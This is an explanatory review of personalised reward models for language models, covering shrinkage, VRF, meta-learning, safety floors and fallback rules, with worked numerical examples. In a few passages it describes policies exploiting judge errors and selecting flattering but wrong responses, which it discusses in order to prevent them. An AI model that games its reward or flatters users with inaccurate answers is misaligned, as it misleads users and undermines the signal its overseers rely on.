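A pooled reward has plenty of data, but it misjudges people whose tastes differ from the average. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* that if half of users prefer formal answers and half prefer casual ones, a pooled reward scores the two styles about equally and satisfies neither group.

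Optimising against a pooled reward exaggerates the majority's preference. A reward that slightly favours bullet points can lead a policy to use them almost every time. For someone who prefers prose, quality falls from the first step of training, so stopping early doesn't help much. Collecting more comparisons from the same population doesn't help either, because it only measures the majority's preference more precisely.

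Personal rewards can help more when people disagree more. Dong and colleagues found that accuracy varied by up to 36% between methods when users disagreed strongly. At least 30% of users departed from the majority on 98% of comparisons in the synthetic P-SOUPS data, but on only 27% of comparisons in the Reddit summary data. On the Reddit data, almost every method, including the pooled reward, did about equally well. The case for personal rewards is therefore strongest for a minority of users, and an average over all users can hide most of the benefit.

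### Checking what the system believes about the user

To catch mistakes in user profiles, Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on their annotators' judgements of extracted attributes. The trained model had an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best prompted LLM. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged attributes that were problematic) and recall (the share of problematic attributes that were flagged).

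The reported figures imply that about 35 of every 100 test attributes were problematic. The verifier would flag about 33 of those and 23 that were fine. These false alarms matter less if the system revises flagged attributes instead of deleting them. In a trial on 250 attributes, sending the flagged ones back to the extraction model raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

An accepted attribute isn't necessarily useful. Changing "is learning French" to "once asked for a French translation" makes the attribute accurate, but it may no longer help with any future response.

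Zhang and colleagues also used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B to choose which attributes matter for a prompt. Its precision rose from 0.27 to 0.61, while its recall fell from 0.94 to 0.67. If about 17 of 100 attributes were relevant, the original model would select about 61, including 16 relevant ones, and the trained model would select 19, including 12 relevant ones. Training therefore removes most of the irrelevant attributes but also a few useful ones. Rewording the prompt had brought only marginal gains.

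The researchers tested both tools only on annotations from their own study and say the results may not apply to other users or subjects. The annotators were also strangers to the users. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving users direct control over what a system remembers and when it uses those memories, which would let users correct mistakes that no annotator could spot.

They found no equivalent fix for the third stage, judging the finished response, where trained reward models' scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings. They also didn't train a response-writing policy on a reward that used the corrected profiles, so the evidence for both tools covers only accuracy.

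### Borrowing from other users

A reward based on a handful of comparisons is very noisy. Statisticians deal with this by shrinkage, which pulls an uncertain estimate towards the population average:

personal reward = w × user's own estimate + (1 − w) × population average

w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of comparisons from the user, and k is the noise variance of one comparison divided by the variance of tastes between users. When n = k, the user's data and the population average get equal weight.

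Suppose the average user scores a bulleted answer 0.4 higher than the same answer in prose, and this gap varies between users with a standard deviation of 0.45, or a variance of about 0.2. Suppose also that each comparison estimates a user's own gap with a noise variance of 4, about what a single Bradley-Terry choice between closely matched answers provides. Then k is 4/0.2, or 20.

Suppose a user's comparisons average −0.6, which favours prose. With 5 comparisons, w is 0.20 and the blended gap is +0.20, so the reward still favours bullet points. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, a policy that started with equal shares of the two formats would use bullet points 88% of the time. With 100 comparisons, w is 0.83 and the gap is −0.43, and the policy would use prose 99% of the time.

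The table shows how often chance would produce a reward that favours the format the user likes less.

| User's true gap | Comparisons | Own data only | With shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 (average taste) | 5 | 33% | 1% |
| −0.6 (unusual taste) | 5 | 25% | 87% |
| +0.4 (average taste) | 100 | 2% | 1% |
| −0.6 (unusual taste) | 100 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

With 5 comparisons, shrinkage almost eliminates mistakes for a user with average tastes, but makes them the usual result for a user with unusual tastes. It still helps on average, because only about one user in 80 has a gap of −0.6 or lower, but the users it harms are those who most need a personal reward. By 100 comparisons, this harm has nearly disappeared.

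A developer can reduce this cost by pulling the estimate of each user's preferences towards those of similar people instead of towards the overall average. Lee and colleagues do this with a method called VRF, which learns several styles of preference from the whole population. It then estimates where a new user lies among them, giving more weight to the more informative comparisons.

Their tests suggest that accuracy depends on the target of the pull. On simulated users with very diverse tastes, accuracy was 95.3% with a pull towards the learned styles, 93.3% with no pull, and 91.7% with a pull towards a single standard bell curve. The order was the same for real users from PRISM, at 61.8%, 60.8% and 60.2%, although the gap between the last two is within the variation between runs. Pulling too strongly towards the learned styles lowered accuracy.

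### How much does borrowing help?

For new users, the gains over a pooled reward have been small on real data. *One Adapts to Any* uses meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly. It learns starting weights for a mix of basic reward functions, then adjusts them using a few comparisons from each new user. The table shows how accurately each method predicts new users' choices. The two studies prepared their data differently, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

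| Method and data | Data from each new user | Pooled reward | Personal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF, simulated users | 9 comparisons | 90.5% | 81.1% |
| VRF, simulated users | 9 comparisons | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| VRF, PRISM | about 10 comparisons | 60.2% | 61.6% |
| Meta-learning, PRISM | about 3 conversations | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| Meta-learning, Reddit summaries | 50 comparisons | 67.8% | 69.0% |

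The meta-learning method reached 65.2% on PRISM and 69.6% on the summaries with a newer underlying reward model. The lower figures in the table are a fairer comparison with the pooled reward because both come from the same underlying model.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), which introduced PReF, claims that five samples from a new user are enough to beat a standard reward model. Lee and colleagues' test produced a conflicting result. PReF beat the pooled reward for users in its training data, by 94.4% to 90.3%, but did much worse for new users. It probably failed because it had to estimate a new user's weights from so few comparisons, though differences in implementation may also have contributed.

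Another approach is to group users into prototypes. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues combine several scoring schemes for the user with the preferences of similar users. They report an average improvement of about 2.3% on existing benchmarks, and about 3% more from this combination.

A reward model could be accurate on average and still predict some people's preferences very badly. *One Adapts to Any* reports 38% accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new PRISM users, which is worse than guessing, but chance could explain this. If every user had nine test comparisons, about the number in Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM, and the model were 65% accurate for everyone, the tenth with the lowest scores would still average about 37%. Identifying the users a model really fails would take more comparisons from each person.

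During training, the meta-learning method gives extra weight to the users whose preferences it predicts worst. Focusing on the hardest half of users worked better overall than focusing on the hardest tenth, and the narrower focus didn't help even the worst-served users.

Lee and colleagues also tried light optimisation. GPT-5 mini wrote eight responses to each prompt in different styles, and each reward model picked one. GPT-5.1, which had the user's profile, compared each method's choice with the pooled reward model's choice, and VRF had the highest win rate. The users themselves didn't judge the responses, and choosing among eight is a weak test of whether a reward can withstand training. Seo and Lee report that their checklist-based reward improved personalised writing as well as accuracy. Neither result shows what would happen under stronger optimisation.

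### Showing examples instead of training on a score

A developer can put a user's past choices in the prompt and leave the policy's parameters unchanged. No optimisation process then searches for responses that exploit a personal judge's errors. Rezk and colleagues tested this approach on title writing and evaluated what the models wrote as well as how accurately they ranked responses. For the larger models, prompting with past choices produced better titles than reward-guided decoding.

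The model has to be capable enough to learn from the examples. When Dong and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model a user's three most relevant past comparisons, it predicted the user's choices little better than chance. A written description may work less well than examples, since in *PRISM-X* the model prompted with a description was less popular than the generic model.

A model can still pick up bad habits from examples. If a user has tended to choose flattering responses, the model may imitate them, but it isn't trained over thousands of steps to find the most effective flattery.

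### Setting a minimum standard

Personal preferences shouldn't be able to outweigh accuracy or safety. To prevent this, the system can discard responses that score too low on a general reward, then use the personal reward to choose among the rest. Adding the two rewards together doesn't guarantee the same protection, because a high enough personal score can make up for a bad general score.

Suppose a user asks for feedback on a business plan, and the floor is a general score of 0.5. The scores are invented.

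| Response | General score | Personal score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, generic | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Accurate, in the user's preferred style | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Flattering and wrong | −1.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The sum selects the flattering response. The floor removes it, and the personal score then selects the accurate response in the user's preferred style.

If the general score reflects majority taste, a high floor would also remove good responses for unusual users, such as very short answers for someone who wants them. The floor should therefore cover only matters on which taste shouldn't count. The filter in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* keeps pairs if "two completely reasonable people" could disagree about which response is better, and excludes those in which a response is factually wrong or nonsensical. A developer could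 use the same test to decide which comparisons should train the personal reward and which the general one.

Dong and colleagues found that personalised reward models became worse at recognising safe responses. That is a reason to set a floor, a minimum score that each response must get from a general reward model, but they didn't test one. Han and colleagues trained policies with a separate safety reward, combined with the other rewards in a weighted sum, and safety scores still fell. A strict floor might do better, but a policy trained against it could learn to exploit errors in the general reward model too.

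### Falling back to the generic response

If a judge can't tell whether a personalised response is better, the system can send the generic one. This can help even when the judge is weak. Suppose personalised responses are better than generic ones by 0.1 on average, but the difference varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score correlates with this difference at 0.3, and the system personalises only when it predicts an improvement.

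| Rule | Responses personalised | Average gain over generic |
|---|---|---|
| Always personalise | 100% | 0.10 |
| Fall back, judge correctly scaled | 63% | 0.18 |
| Fall back, judge overrates personalisation by 0.3 | 91% | 0.14 |
| Fall back, perfect judge | 54% | 0.45 |

All the LLM judges in Zhang and colleagues' study overrated personalised responses, so a developer should first estimate that bias from human ratings and subtract it from the judges' scores. Even with a correctly scaled judge, about 39% of the personalised responses in this example would be worse than the generic ones. Requiring a larger predicted improvement before personalising would lower that share, but fewer responses would be personalised.

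The rule also requires the judge's confidence to be realistic. Lee and colleagues measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and the observed frequency of users' choices. On PRISM, VRF reduced this gap from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7. On Reddit summaries, where there was more data per user, VRF's gap was slightly larger than the pooled reward's, at 12.2 points against 11.6.

VRF's uncertainty estimate can be high because a user has provided few comparisons or because their preferences vary. One PRISM user had consistent preferences but only three comparisons, and mainly needs to provide more data. Another had ten comparisons spread over five styles. This user may want different things in different situations, so more data won't necessarily produce a single clear preference.

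Lee and colleagues tested how accurate these estimates are, but they did not test a system that falls back on them. Training the policy against the same judge would probably make the rule fail, because the policy would learn to write responses that the judge confidently overrates. The fallback decision should therefore use a judge that is not used in training, and the developer should check its decisions against users' ratings.

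### Asking the user

Asking users directly can reveal a preference that would otherwise take many comparisons to infer. In the shrinkage example, a user with a gap of −0.6 would need about 14 comparisons before prose received the higher reward on average. Asking "Do you prefer bullet points or prose?" takes one turn, although people don't always choose what they say they prefer.

Whether the system should ask the user a question depends on how uncertain it is and how much the question burdens the user. Suppose it must choose between two formats, and the penalty is 1 point for the wrong format and 0.1 for asking. If the formats are equally likely to be right, guessing has an average penalty of 0.5, so asking is better. If one is 95% likely to be right, choosing it has an average penalty of only 0.05, so guessing is better. Asking becomes more worthwhile when the system can remember the answer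 and reuse it.

People seem to make similar trade-offs. In *Act or Clarify?* (2026), participants answered questions from customers whose preferences were either uncertain or almost known. They were more inclined to ask for clarification when uncertainty was high, but this effect depended on the drawbacks of the alternatives. With only a few options, for example, listing them all can be easier than asking.

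*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether language models adapt to how much they know about a user's preference. Models either choose from four responses, two of which use a suitable strategy, or write their own. An LLM jury classifies the strategy of the written responses, and a simulated user decides whether they are acceptable. The benchmark tests how models choose a strategy, but not whether they keep that skill after training on a personal reward. The jury and the simulated user may also share the biases of other LLM judges.

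Training for immediate approval may discourage a model from asking questions, as it seems to have done in the models Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions. A developer who wants a model to keep asking may need to reward useful questions separately, or collect ratings at the end of the conversation, when users can tell whether the questions helped.
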